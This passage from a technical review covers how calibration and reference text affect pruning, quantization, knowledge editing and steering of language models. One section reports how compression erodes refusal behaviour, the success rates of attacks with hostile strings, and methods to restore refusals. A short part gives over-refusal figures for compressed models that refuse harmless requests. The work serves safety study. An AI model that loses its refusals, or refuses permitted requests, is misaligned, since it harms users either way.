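Calibrating on the mathematics problems gave the best mathematics score, but only by 0.3 points over the private corpus, which gave the best average. Salim and colleagues conclude that diverse text resembling a model's training data can match or beat text chosen for the task. They also found that calibrating on English text preserved performance across seven languages until pruning became aggressive. But both calibration sets in that comparison appear to have been in English, so it doesn't show how well calibrating on text in each language would have worked.

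Every pruned version beat the original, which is odd. Losing a few unhelpful experts may improve a model, but the tests may also have measured the original's ability poorly. When Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried the same selection method on the same model in *OMP-MoE*, the MMLU score fell from 56.6% to 54.7% with a quarter of the experts removed and to 36.7% with half removed. Salim and colleagues, by contrast, report that they could remove about half the experts before performance fell below the original's.

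Even if their figures are right, they conflict less with the code results than they seem to. MathQA, like MMLU, is a multiple-choice test, and multiple-choice scores also changed little when Liu and colleagues switched between C4 and code. As in the experiments on dense models, the calibration text mattered most when the model had to write out its answer.

Li and colleagues' own method shows the same contrast. It selects the experts to keep one at a time, each time adding the one that brings the layer's output on the calibration text closest to the original. An expert that the router rarely chooses affects the output for few tokens, so it tends to be added late or not at all. They calibrated on 64 samples of Wikipedia text and removed half the experts from Qwen3-30B. The pruned model kept 93.3% of its average score on six mostly multiple-choice tests but only 59.6% of its GSM8K score, which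 fell from 89.1% to 53.1%. Switching the calibration text between Wikipedia and C4 changed the best average on eight general tests by just 1.3 points.

Pruning with general calibration text doesn't always destroy a model's mathematical ability. When Liu and colleagues used REAP with C4 as the calibration data to remove half the experts from a later version of the same model, its GSM8K score fell only from 92.3% to 89.5%, but it lost nearly all its ability to write code. An engineer can't assume that an ability will disappear because the calibration text doesn't cover it, or that one technical ability will survive because another did.

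### Choosing between breadth and a match

For a model that will do one known job, these results suggest calibrating on text from that job, especially when half the experts are removed. Someone pruning a programming assistant would lose little by mixing in an equal amount of general text, and this would somewhat protect the model's ability to give explanations and answer the ordinary questions that come with programming.

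Broad calibration text is the better choice when the publisher doesn't know what people will use the model for, but only if it varies in ways that affect which experts the router selects. C4 covers an enormous range of topics but contains too little code to meet this condition. A smaller set with web pages, programs, worked mathematics and conversations would probably be safer, and a model that reads images would need charts and documents as well as photographs. The publisher should then test each of these abilities by having the model produce full answers. If one has collapsed, adding more of the matching text may restore it, but keeping more experts is more reliable, because when the number kept is fixed, each expert saved by the new text displaces another.

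## Does the data decide whether safety behaviour survives?

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and compression can weaken this behaviour even when it uses no calibration text. Some evidence suggests that the choice of text affects how much the behaviour weakens, but it comes mainly from one small pruning experiment. Adding harmful requests to the text can help restore refusals, but the published repairs also change what the compression program minimises, leave many weights uncompressed, or train the model further.

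### Losing refusals without any calibration text

While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache. Some operators round these numbers to save memory. Rounding them leaves the weights unchanged, and its simple forms need no calibration text. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested it on eleven models in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. With the cache at 4 bits, Mistral-7B answered 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 90.3%. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits.

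Crude pruning that requires no calibration text can also badly weaken safety behaviour. When Chhabra and Khalili deleted the smallest half of Llama-2-7B-Chat's weights, the share of plain harmful requests it answered rose from 16% to 60%.

Storing the weights in 4 bits usually does less harm. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, had five linguists rate Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 1,067 difficult safety questions. The linguists judged 7.4% of the full-precision model's answers unsafe, compared with 7.8% for a 4-bit version made with the QUIK method and 13.5% for a 2-bit version made with QuIP#. The 2-bit version gave garbled answers to another 6.3% of the questions.

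The safest method depends on the model. Kharinaev and colleagues compared three 4-bit methods using an automatic judge. QUIK was the safest on Llama and the least safe on Mistral-7B, where the share of safe answers fell from 84.8% to 76.4%. The methods differ in much more than their use of calibration text, so this comparison doesn't show what effect the text had.

### The same pruning method with different text

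Chhabra and Khalili ran the most direct test of the calibration text's effect. They compared refusals with ordinary instructions as calibration data for Wanda, on Llama 2 as well as on Llama 3, the case described earlier. For both models, they used refusals from Llama 2 and filtered anything related to safety out of the ordinary instructions. The refusal examples followed the work of Wei, Huang and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that the parts of a model responsible for its safety behaviour are sparse.

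The table gives attack success rates for plain harmful requests and for requests with hostile strings added. The two tests used different request formats, so the columns can't be compared with each other.

| Model | Version | Plain requests | With hostile strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Original | 16% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | Wanda, refusals | 17% | 13% |
| Llama 2 | Wanda, ordinary instructions | 17% | 24% |
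| Llama 2 | Smallest weights removed, no text | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 3 | Original | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3 | Wanda, refusals | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3 | Wanda, ordinary instructions | 4% | 13% |

With the hostile strings, attacks succeeded more often on both models when the calibration text was ordinary instructions than when it was refusals. On plain requests, the choice of text made no difference to Llama 2 and only a small difference to Llama 3. Even with ordinary instructions, Wanda preserved Llama 2's refusals much better than pruning without any calibration text did.

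The test set had only 100 harmful requests, so the gaps of 11 and 9 percentage points correspond to 11 and 9 requests, or about two standard errors each. The test requests also came from the same collection as the refusal examples, which may have made those examples unusually good calibration data for this test. Meta released the two models in 2023 and 2024, so the figures may not hold for current models.

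The experiment also compared two extremes, one text full of refusals and one with none. Chhabra and Khalili didn't try Wanda with general web pages, the usual calibration text, and they didn't try a mixture either. Calibrating on refusals alone reduced Llama 2's general ability somewhat. Its average over five ordinary tests was 59.5%, compared with 61.2% after calibration on ordinary instructions. For Llama 3 the difference was only 0.3 points. Mixtures worked well for code, so adding some refusals to general text might keep most of the benefit with a smaller loss of general ability, but this is a guess.

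It is unclear why the text had this effect. Chhabra and Khalili attribute the loss of safety after pruning to a change in the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. But their measurements don't fit this well. Llama 3's refusal direction changed more after calibration on refusals than after calibration on ordinary instructions (scores of 0.73 and 0.90, where 1 means no change), yet the version calibrated on refusals was harder to attack. Llama 2 showed the same pattern.

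An intact refusal direction doesn't guarantee that a model will still refuse harmful requests, either. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found a refusal-direction similarity above 0.97 in every GPTQ and AWQ version tested, including one whose refusal rate had fallen by 68 percentage points. Measuring the refusal direction is therefore a poor substitute for sending the compressed model harmful requests and reading its answers.

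### When the text also trains the model

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a much larger effect of the data in *Q-resafe*, but calibration alone didn't cause it. They quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat to 4 bits with AQLM, using ten examples each time. The attack success rate rose from 0.3% in the original model to 18.5% with ordinary chats, 75.5% with examples that encouraged compliance without containing harmful requests, and 77.4% with harmful requests and harmful answers.

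In these experiments, AQLM also fine-tunes the model on the examples, which trains it to produce the answers they contain. The results hardly depended on how coarsely AQLM rounded the weights. At 8 bits, the three rates were 17.1%, 73.3% and 75.3%. This suggests that the harmful examples did most of their damage through fine-tuning. Anyone who uses such a method with a ready-made dataset should therefore check the dataset as carefully as they would check training data.

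AWQ would have allowed a cleaner test, since it measures activations without fine-tuning the model. It needs calibration text, for which Chhabra and Khalili used the Pile. But Chen and colleagues list AWQ as needing no dataset and give it the same score in all three data conditions, so their experiment doesn't show whether harmful or harmless text changes refusals under AWQ.

Their headline AWQ figure for Llama 2, 42.4%, isn't comparable with the original model's 0.3% or with the AQLM results, because it comes from a stronger kind of attack. That attack already succeeded against the original model between 18% and 30% of the time, depending on the settings. Some of their other figures are inconsistent. For example, they give the attack success rate against Gemma after AQLM with harmful examples as 55.4% in a table and 67.3% in the text.

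### Repairing refusals

Ordinary calibration is designed to preserve whatever the model already does on the calibration text. Including harmful requests in that text can therefore protect refusals that the model still makes. But if fine-tuning has made the model answer such requests, accurate compression will preserve the harmful answers.

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, address this problem by using a different objective for each kind of text. On 50 harmless examples, the program keeps each layer's output close to what it was, as usual. On 150 harmful examples, it instead pushes the activations away from those that harmless requests produce. To find the boundary between the two, Tan and colleagues train a simple classifier for each layer, using the model as it was before fine-tuning. The penalty for a harmful example is

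log(1 + exp(−(u · h + b)))

where h is the compressed layer's activation vector and u and b are the classifier's weights and offset. The penalty shrinks as h moves further onto the harmful side of the boundary, so the compressed model should find it easier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

They tested this on a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat that they had fine-tuned on a dataset with 10% harmful examples. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 44.2% of test requests. Quantizing it to 8 bits with their method lowered this to 8.7%, while its score on the MMLU exam fell only from 48.3% to 47.8%.

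The 75% share of harmful examples is a compromise. When half the examples were harmful, the rate of harmful answers was 15.8% and the exam score was no better. When all of them were harmful, the rate fell sharply, but the model no longer wrote coherent answers. The 75% figure isn't a guide to how many harmful requests to include when calibrating GPTQ or Wanda, because those methods apply the same objective to every example.

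Another approach keeps ordinary calibration text and changes only the objective. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, calibrate on 128 samples from WikiText-2. They compare the next-token probabilities of three models: the compressed model (q), the original chat model (p) and the base model (b), which is the version from before the developer trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The program minimises

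D(p, q) − 0.75 D(b, q)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term covers the 500 tokens to which the chat model gives the highest probability. The second covers the 500 tokens on which the chat and base models disagree most. Minimising the whole expression keeps the compressed model close to the chat model and pushes it away from the base model.

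With weights and activations both at 4 bits, Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.1% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. It scored 57.5% with the best existing method and 62.6% at full precision. On Qwen2-7B, the gain over that method was only 0.3 points. Changing the factor from 0.75 to 0.5 lowered the Llama score to 58.1%, and changing it to 1 lowered the score to 59.0%.

This method adds only about four minutes to a 22-minute job, and nobody has to collect harmful requests. But it needs the base model, which not every developer releases. It also treats every difference between the chat model and the base model as worth preserving, whether in safety, tone or formatting. Wee and colleagues didn't test other calibration texts, so it isn't clear how much the choice of text still matters under their objective.

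Chen and colleagues repair the model after quantizing it. They give the same prompts to the original and the compressed model, then train the compressed one to prefer the original's answers. To protect its other abilities, they update only the weights they measure as most important for safety. Updating 60% of the weights reduced the attack success rate of a 4-bit Llama 2 from 42.2% to 1.8% and took 1.2 GPU-hours. The prompts were ordinary chats, so the repair apparently didn't require harmful text.

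### Protecting weights, and refusals in other languages

It is also possible to leave the most important weights uncompressed. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, give each weight a safety score of

I(safety) − β I(general)

where I is the average squared gradient of the model's error on a set of texts, a measure of how sensitive the error is to that weight. They use 128 harmful requests for the safety term and 128 ordinary instructions for the general term, and set β to 1. They add a similar score for fairness, based on examples of stereotypes. The 60% of weights with the highest totals stay at 16 bits, and AWQ stores the rest in 4.

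Al Hakim and colleagues tested refusals in English, Korean and Arabic. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received a safe answer. The remaining answers include harmful, irrelevant and nonsensical ones.

| Model | Version | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPTQ | 78.7 | 6.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AWQ | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
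| Llama 3.1 8B | AWQ, protected weights | 90.3 | 66.1 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 87.1 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GPTQ | 87.0 | 74.5 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AWQ | 87.7 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AWQ, protected weights | 88.6 | 90.1 | 89.1 |

GPTQ left Qwen's safety in English almost unchanged but lowered it by 7 points in Korean and 9 in Arabic, drops that an English-only safety test would have missed. English calibration text may partly explain them, but Al Hakim and colleagues kept each method's original calibration data and didn't try calibrating in other languages. Llama was also far less safe in Korean and Arabic than in English before compression.

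The gains from protecting weights are larger than preservation alone can explain. Keeping weights at their original precision should bring Llama's Korean score back towards the original model's 15%, but the score rose to 66%. One possibility is that the model now refuses more requests of every kind. The safety tests can't rule this out because they contained no harmless requests.

Protection also undoes much of the memory saving from compression. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4, the average is 11.2 bits per weight, making the model nearly three times as large as a fully 4-bit one. Protecting only 20% lowers the average to 6.4 bits. In one English test of Llama, the model gave harmful answers to 4.8% of requests with 20% of the weights protected and 4.3% with 60%, compared with 6.1% for the original. However, its SafetyBench score was 2.7 points below the original's with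 20% protected and 0.8 points below with 60%.

### Fairness

Compression can make a model either more or less fair. Al Hakim and colleagues used several tests, including CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a less stereotyped one, with 50 as the ideal score. In English, Llama scored 65.1 at full precision, 64.3 with AWQ and 66.1 with GPTQ. When the researchers combined all their fairness measures, every compressed version of Gemma and Llama scored worse than the original, but many compressed versions of Qwen scored better.

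A large drop in fairness on another test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the original model couldn't do the task. The models had to recognise toxic comments that mention groups such as women or religious minorities. Gemma's fairness score fell from 0.487 to 0.412 with AWQ, and protecting weights restored it to 0.477, but guessing would score 0.5.

These results partly answer Frantar and colleagues' call for a study of compression and bias, but they don't show whether different calibration text would make a compressed model fairer. The text does matter for weight protection, because the stereotype examples help determine which weights stay precise. Al Hakim and colleagues used English examples, so the method may be less effective against stereotypes that are common only in other languages.

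### Refusing too much

Safety tests should also measure over-refusal, or how often a model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. A nurse who asks for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller needs an answer, even though a poisoner might ask a similar question.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou measured both kinds of error in their study of the key-value cache. With the cache at 2 bits, the model Yi-9B refused 85.2% of safe requests, up from 2.0%, and answered 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused. Compression had badly damaged the model's ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, rather than simply making it more or less cautious.

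Safety scores can also mislead when a model is broken, because nonsense can count as safe or harmful depending on how the test works. When Tan and colleagues reduced both weights and activations to 4 bits, only 2.9% of the answers were harmful, but the model's exam score had fallen to 28.4%, close to guessing. They rightly call the low rate of harmful answers meaningless. Al Hakim and colleagues had the opposite problem with an 8-bit version of Gemma. It wrote irrelevant text, but their automatic scoring gave it an attack success rate of 100% on two tests.

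Calibrating on refusals alone risks over-refusal. Chhabra and Khalili checked their pruned models on ordinary benchmarks, but these contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous. A better calibration set might pair each harmful request with a harmless one that sounds similar, and include a suitable response to each. The developer would still have to decide which borderline requests the model should answer.

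### Why quality scores can't certify safety

Engineers often check a compressed model's general quality first and test its safety only if something looks wrong. Kadadekar tested whether this is enough on 45 compressed versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. The versions included GGUF files at several sizes and 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ models. Kadadekar measured quality partly with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a model's answers with that of reference answers.

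In nine versions, quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points. A tenth version narrowly missed the quality limit. In the worst case, a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, the refusal rate fell by 68 percentage points while BERTScore rose by 8.5 points, so a quality check alone would have suggested that compression had improved the model.

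Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. GGUF files at about 5 bits or more changed refusals by less than 3 points, according to an automatic judge. The calibration text that AWQ and GPTQ use may not be the cause, because the methods differ in other ways and Kadadekar didn't vary the text.

A stricter quality threshold wouldn't solve the problem. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures. In every pair, higher quality went with greater safety in some models and less safety in others. To check the automatic judge, Kadadekar had a second model relabel 11,470 answers, and none of the ten dangerous versions changed category. But the tests covered only single English requests, and no human rated the answers.

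Kadadekar also found that dangerous versions tended to begin their refusals in more varied ways than the original did. A score based on this and three related features identified all ten dangerous versions and left 23 of the 45 in a low-risk group. The score could help engineers decide which models to test first, but Kadadekar tuned it on the same models and warns against using it unchanged elsewhere.

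Perplexity is also an unreliable guide to how many refusals a model loses. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals in the cache experiment while its perplexity rose by only 3%. At 3 bits, Llama 3.1's perplexity rose to 31, but it lost only 1.7% of its refusals.

A safety benchmark may not measure refusals. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been deliberately modified to remove its refusals. It scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, the same as the original, but linguists judged 37.0% of its answers unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the original. In Al Hakim and colleagues' tests, GPTQ lowered Llama's SafetyBench score from 76.5% to 34.7%, but the share of harmful answers on one test rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%.

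SafetyBench measures whether a model can pick the safe option from a list, not whether it refuses harmful requests. Wee and colleagues relied mainly on SafetyBench and compared resistance to attacks in only one model, which weakens the case for the contrastive loss. Anyone choosing calibration text to protect refusals should instead test the compressed model by having it write full answers to harmful and harmless requests in every language its users speak.

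## What does a knowledge edit leave intact?

Knowledge editing changes a fact in a model's outputs, such as the name of a company's chief executive, by directly altering some of the model's weights. It takes far less compute than retraining. The person making the edit wants every other output to stay the same, but nobody can list them all, so the common methods use a preservation corpus, usually text from Wikipedia, to represent them.

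### Keys, values and the preserved set

Each block of a language model contains a feed-forward network, which multiplies an activation by one matrix, applies a simple function and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. Most editing methods change W in a few blocks. The input to W is a vector called the key, k, and the output is a vector called the value, v = Wk. In "The chief executive of Acme is", the key at the last token of "Acme" identifies the subject, and the value makes the model more likely to produce a particular name. Treating W as a memory is a simplification. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the layer where these methods write a fact need not be where the model stores it.

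To make an edit, the program searches for a new value that makes the model give the new answer. The difference between the new value and the old one is the required change, r. When many facts are edited at once, their keys form the columns of a matrix K and the required changes form the columns of R. The program then looks for a weight change ΔW that satisfies ΔW K = R.

The preserved set, K₀, contains the keys for everything the model should handle as before, so ideally ΔW K₀ = 0. Nobody can collect all of those keys, so researchers usually estimate K₀ from 100,000 random Wikipedia items (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *AlphaEdit*). *AnyEdit++* (2026) still follows this "standard MEMIT setting".

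### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

MEMIT, a widely used method that can write thousands of facts at once, minimises

‖ΔW K − R‖² + λ tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ)

The first term is the error on the new facts. The second is the disturbance to the preserved set, and it is the same quantity that compression methods minimise. C is K₀K₀ᵀ divided by the number of tokens, and λ sets how much the disturbance counts. The solution is

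ΔW = RKᵀ(KKᵀ + λC)⁻¹

As λ shrinks towards zero, this approaches the edit that writes the new facts exactly while disturbing the preserved set as little as possible:

ΔW = R(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

For a single fact, the formula also gives the effect on any other input x:

ΔW x = r × (kᵀC⁻¹x) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The fraction is the share of the change that x receives. Suppose keys have only two entries, encyclopaedia articles use the first and programs use the second, and the new fact has the key (1, 1). On Wikipedia, the average squared size is 1 for the first entry and 0.01 for the second. An article with the input (1, 0) receives 1% of the change, and a program with the input (0, 1) receives 99%. If the preservation corpus used both entries equally, each would receive half.

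In this example, an edit that leaves articles undisturbed must disturb programs. A real key in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 entries, which leaves more room for edits that disturb neither.

AlphaEdit replaces the penalty with a hard constraint. It splits C into perpendicular directions, discards those that the preservation corpus uses more than a tiny amount, and builds a matrix P that projects onto the rest. Every edit passes through P, so in theory ΔW K₀ is exactly zero. But this confines edits to directions that Wikipedia hardly uses, and mathematics or code may depend on some of them.

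Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT.

### Why the text enters only through C

R and K come from the new facts and the model, so C is the only part of the closed formula that depends on the preservation corpus. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove in *Moir* that also measuring which of the layer's outputs matter most to the model's answers would make no difference to the edit here.

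Weighting errors in the important outputs more heavily does not change the best edit. With a weighting matrix G, the objective becomes tr(G ΔW C ΔWᵀ). Let D be any further change to the solution above that does not affect the new facts, so DK = 0. Adding D introduces the cross term 2 tr(G ΔW C Dᵀ). For the solution above, the product ΔW C ends in Kᵀ, and KᵀDᵀ = 0, so the cross term is zero for every G. D therefore cannot lower the objective.

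Neither MEMIT's formula, which uses a penalty, nor AlphaEdit's, which uses a projection, contains G. With any of the three methods, two preservation corpora that give the same C produce exactly the same edit.

### Replacing Wikipedia

Kwon and colleagues tested the choice of corpus on OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, whose developers published its pretraining data. They used MEMIT to write 2,000 deliberately false statements into the model at once, all from the standard CounterFact collection. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and MMLU (multiple choice).

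| Preservation corpus | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 77.3 | 39.0 | 59.2 |
| Usual copy of Wikipedia | 35.2 | 14.0 | 52.7 |
| Another copy of Wikipedia | 37.8 | 23.2 | 55.0 |
| Pretraining mixture | 48.5 | 23.8 | 55.2 |
| Text written by the model | 48.3 | 26.8 | 54.8 |

Switching from the usual Wikipedia text to the pretraining mixture recovered about a third of the lost mathematical ability and two-fifths of the lost programming ability. The edits became somewhat weaker, with accuracy falling from 83% to 79% on the new facts and from 44% to about 38% on paraphrased questions about them.

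Kwon and colleagues attribute the damage to the narrowness of encyclopaedic prose, but the results with the second copy of Wikipedia complicate this explanation for code. With the pretraining mixture, the model solved only one more of HumanEval's 164 problems than it did with that copy, so most of the programming gain doesn't depend on having programs in the corpus. The evidence for their explanation is stronger in mathematics, where using the second copy recovered little of the loss.

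The mixture was also far from an ideal test of breadth, because by weight it was 95.4% web pages, 2.1% code and 0.6% mathematics. Kwon and colleagues didn't try a corpus with much larger shares of code and mathematics, and they acknowledge that a stronger mixture might do better.

The benefit depended on the number of edits. After 1,000, the model scored 64.2% on GSM8K with Wikipedia and 69.2% with the mixture. After 5,000, it scored 0.9% and 5.1%, so neither corpus preserved its math ability.

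### Text from the model itself

Pretraining data is usually private, and later training changes how the model uses its activations, so Kwon and colleagues propose MOIR, which computes C from text that the model writes itself. The model writes 100,000 passages of up to 256 tokens, which takes about two hours. People also use model-written text for compression.

A model normally starts generating from a special token that marks the beginning of a text. When Kwon and colleagues gave OLMo-2 only this token, over 52% of the passages opened with the marker for an assistant's reply, because chat training had made that opening likely. The corpus covered several subjects but few forms of writing, and the samples they print are mostly worked problems, explanations and refusals in the same helpful tone.

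MOIR instead starts each passage with one token drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. The most common opening then accounted for only 0.66% of passages, and the samples included database queries, web code, French, prose and quiz questions. Starting with two to four random tokens preserved the model's abilities less well on average, probably because a string of unrelated tokens leads the model into nonsense. The normal starting token gave the lowest average, although it was slightly better than one random token after 1,000 edits.

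Some of the largest gains came when Kwon and colleagues used AlphaEdit on Qwen3-8B, which scored 88.2% on GSM8K before editing. After 20,000 edits made together, it scored 10.9% with Wikipedia as the calibration data and 79.9% with the model's own text. This comparison is of limited use because the edits themselves also largely failed with Wikipedia, where only 38.8% of the tokens in the new answers were right. The table shows results for fewer edits. "New facts" is the percentage of tokens in the new answers that the model predicted correctly, and "neighbouring facts" is the percentage of related facts that it still got right.

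| Edits | Preservation corpus | New facts | Neighbouring facts | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 together | Wikipedia | 80.9 | 63.1 | 12.4 |
| 5,000 together | Model's own text | 72.8 | 62.5 | 74.6 |
| 10,000 together | Wikipedia | 62.0 | 59.1 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 together | Model's own text | 47.4 | 61.9 | 75.9 |
| 5,000 one at a time | Wikipedia | 81.4 | 57.3 | 0.2 |
| 5,000 one at a time | Model's own text | 85.3 | 36.9 | 56.5 |

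When Kwon and colleagues made the edits together, using the model's own text protected mathematics but weakened the edits. Weaker edits can't explain the protection in the last two rows, where results on the new facts were also better with the model's own text. Nor can they explain it in a test of MEMIT on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where, after 2,000 edits, using the model's own text raised GSM8K from 4.0% to 37.5% and accuracy on the new facts from 91.6% to 93.0%.

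The last two rows also show that Qwen lost many more of the neighbouring facts with its own text than with Wikipedia. The same happened on the other two models after 5,000 edits made one at a time, with drops from 60.5% to 45.1% on OLMo-2 and from 53.6% to 43.3% on Llama. Kwon and colleagues describe MOIR as extending protection rather than redistributing it, but these figures suggest some redistribution occurs. Wikipedia resembles the neighbouring facts, so it is unsurprising that it protects them better.

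Under AlphaEdit, the choice of corpus hardly affected how well OLMo-2 or Llama did at mathematics. Even after 5,000 edits made one at a time, OLMo-2 scored 73.9% on GSM8K with Wikipedia and 75.6% with its own text.

### What locality tests miss

Researchers have long checked whether edits disturb a model's other knowledge, usually with a test of locality, also called specificity. After editing a model's answer about who is chief executive of one company, they might ask it about the chief executive of another. These questions test the same kind of short factual statements as the edits, so a model can pass while losing its ability to solve a mathematics problem or write a program.

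For Qwen, the locality test ranked the versions wrongly. After 5,000 edits made one at a time, the Wikipedia version scored 20 points higher, although it could no longer do school mathematics. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) had already criticised locality tests for sampling too few questions and for asking the model to complete only a few tokens.

Many tests of general ability have a similar gap. Fang and colleagues reported that AlphaEdit preserved Llama 3's general ability after 3,000 edits, but they measured it with MMLU and five language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. *SUIT* (2025) also used MMLU and five short language tasks. Neither set of tests requires the model to write out a solution or a program.

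Many tests are also weak because they supply the correct earlier tokens of an answer and check only whether the model predicts the next one. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) instead let edited models write freely in *CrispEdit*. After 3,000 MEMIT edits, Llama 3 gave the new answer 0.1% of the time and scored zero on GSM8K.

English tests can also miss what happens in other languages. Verma and colleagues found that the second-moment matrices for English and Hindi differ sharply in Llama-3.1-8B, so English text is a poor guide to Hindi here too. The spill-over fraction they measured from an English fact to its translation reached about 0.4 for German but stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu, so an English edit often doesn't reach speakers of those two languages. After AlphaEdit edits in English, the model favored the new answer 97% of the time in English and 59% in Hindi.

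When Verma and colleagues used MEMIT to write many facts at once, the other facts in the batch spilled over onto Hindi and Urdu keys 8 to 20 times as strongly as the matching fact did, and onto German keys 4 to 5 times as strongly. They were studying edits that fail to transfer, and didn't test whether this interference damages a model's Hindi.

### Other explanations for the damage

The editing method itself may also be a cause. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) argue in *BetaEdit* that AlphaEdit fails to protect even the text it was given. Its guarantee requires directions that the preservation corpus never uses, and in practice there usually are none. AlphaEdit treats little-used directions as unused, so each edit slightly disturbs the preserved set. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3, this disturbance kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's.

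BetaEdit puts MEMIT's penalty back into AlphaEdit and extends the projection to cover earlier edits, updating it every 1,000 edits. After 10,000 CounterFact edits made one at a time, Llama 3 scored 57.4% on MMLU and Qwen3-4B scored 59.2%. Without either change, both models fell to 10%.

This is strong evidence that leakage matters, but it doesn't contradict the evidence about the corpus, because Kwon and colleagues are mainly concerned with what the corpus leaves out, and leakage harms what it covers. Liu, Liu and Li measured general ability only with MMLU, so their results don't show whether mathematical and coding ability survived. In *EvoEdit*, Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) similarly blame AlphaEdit's fixed projection, which becomes outdated as edits accumulate, so they update it after every edit.

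Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) object to C itself in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*. The formula for an edit contains C⁻¹, which is largest in the directions that the corpus uses least. If a user phrases a question differently, the key shifts slightly, and C⁻¹ can magnify that shift until the model no longer gives the new answer. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B with several edits about the same subject, rephrasing moved the layer's output by about 26 units on average, while the model could tolerate only about 23. Replacing C with the identity matrix reduced the movement to about 17.

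This "covariance trap" concerns a model's failure to recall new facts when users rephrase their requests, although Kwon and colleagues cite it to explain lost abilities. The proposed remedy is still relevant because it uses an identity matrix, which requires no preservation corpus. Liu, Si and colleagues argue that using this matrix is safe because keys for different subjects are almost perpendicular, with an average similarity of 0.04. That measurement doesn't cover the keys that a model uses for mathematics or code, and small overlaps could add up over thousands of edits.

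### How much can better text prevent?

The best evidence that Wikipedia can be good enough comes from Ikram and colleagues. Their method, CrispEdit, also uses Wikipedia, but it measures both which activations the text produces and how much a change in the weights would affect the model's predictions. It then trains the model on the new facts while blocking weight changes that would greatly affect those predictions. The proof that output importance cancels out doesn't apply to CrispEdit, because the method doesn't fix the layer's new values in advance.

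Llama 3 scored 73.5% on GSM8K before editing. After 3,000 edits from ZsRE, a set of factual questions, it scored 76.0% with CrispEdit and 45.5% with AlphaEdit. It also gave the new answers more often with CrispEdit (80.5%) than with AlphaEdit (70.1%). One possible reason is that CrispEdit can use directions that are common in Wikipedia text, as well as rare ones, when changes there have little effect on predictions.

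CrispEdit worked with as few as 100 Wikipedia samples, but Ikram and colleagues varied only the amount of text, not its kind, and didn't test programming. Fine-tuning a single well-chosen layer, which requires no preservation corpus, kept the GSM8K score at 75.5%. But the fine-tuned model gave the new answer only 25.2% of the time when the question came without a question-and-answer prompt, compared with 57.4% for CrispEdit.

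A better calibration corpus can prevent almost none of the damage or most of it, depending on the model, the method and the number of edits. A better method may prevent as much without a new corpus. The choice of corpus makes little difference for small jobs. After 100 AlphaEdit edits made one at a time, Qwen3-8B scored 87.5% on GSM8K with either corpus. Someone who plans thousands of edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit should try a broader corpus that still includes encyclopaedic text, and test written mathematics and code as well as neighbouring facts as the edits accumulate.

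## How do example prompts shape a steering vector?

Steering changes a model's activations as it generates text, without changing its weights. Its reference data is a contrast set, made up of prompts that bring out a behaviour and prompts that don't. Whereas the reference data in compression and editing represents everything the model should keep, the contrast set specifies what should change, so in practice it defines the behaviour.

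### Two averages and a subtraction

The usual recipe is the difference of means. The engineer picks a layer and a token position, often the last token of the prompt, and records the activation vector h(x) there for every example x. The steering vector is

v = (average of h(x) with the behaviour) − (average of h(x) without it)

During generation, the program replaces the layer's activation h with

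h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. To suppress a behaviour, the program can instead remove the part of every activation that lies along the vector:

h′ = h − (h · r) r

Here r is v scaled to length 1. Engineers typically add a vector at one layer but remove it at all of them.

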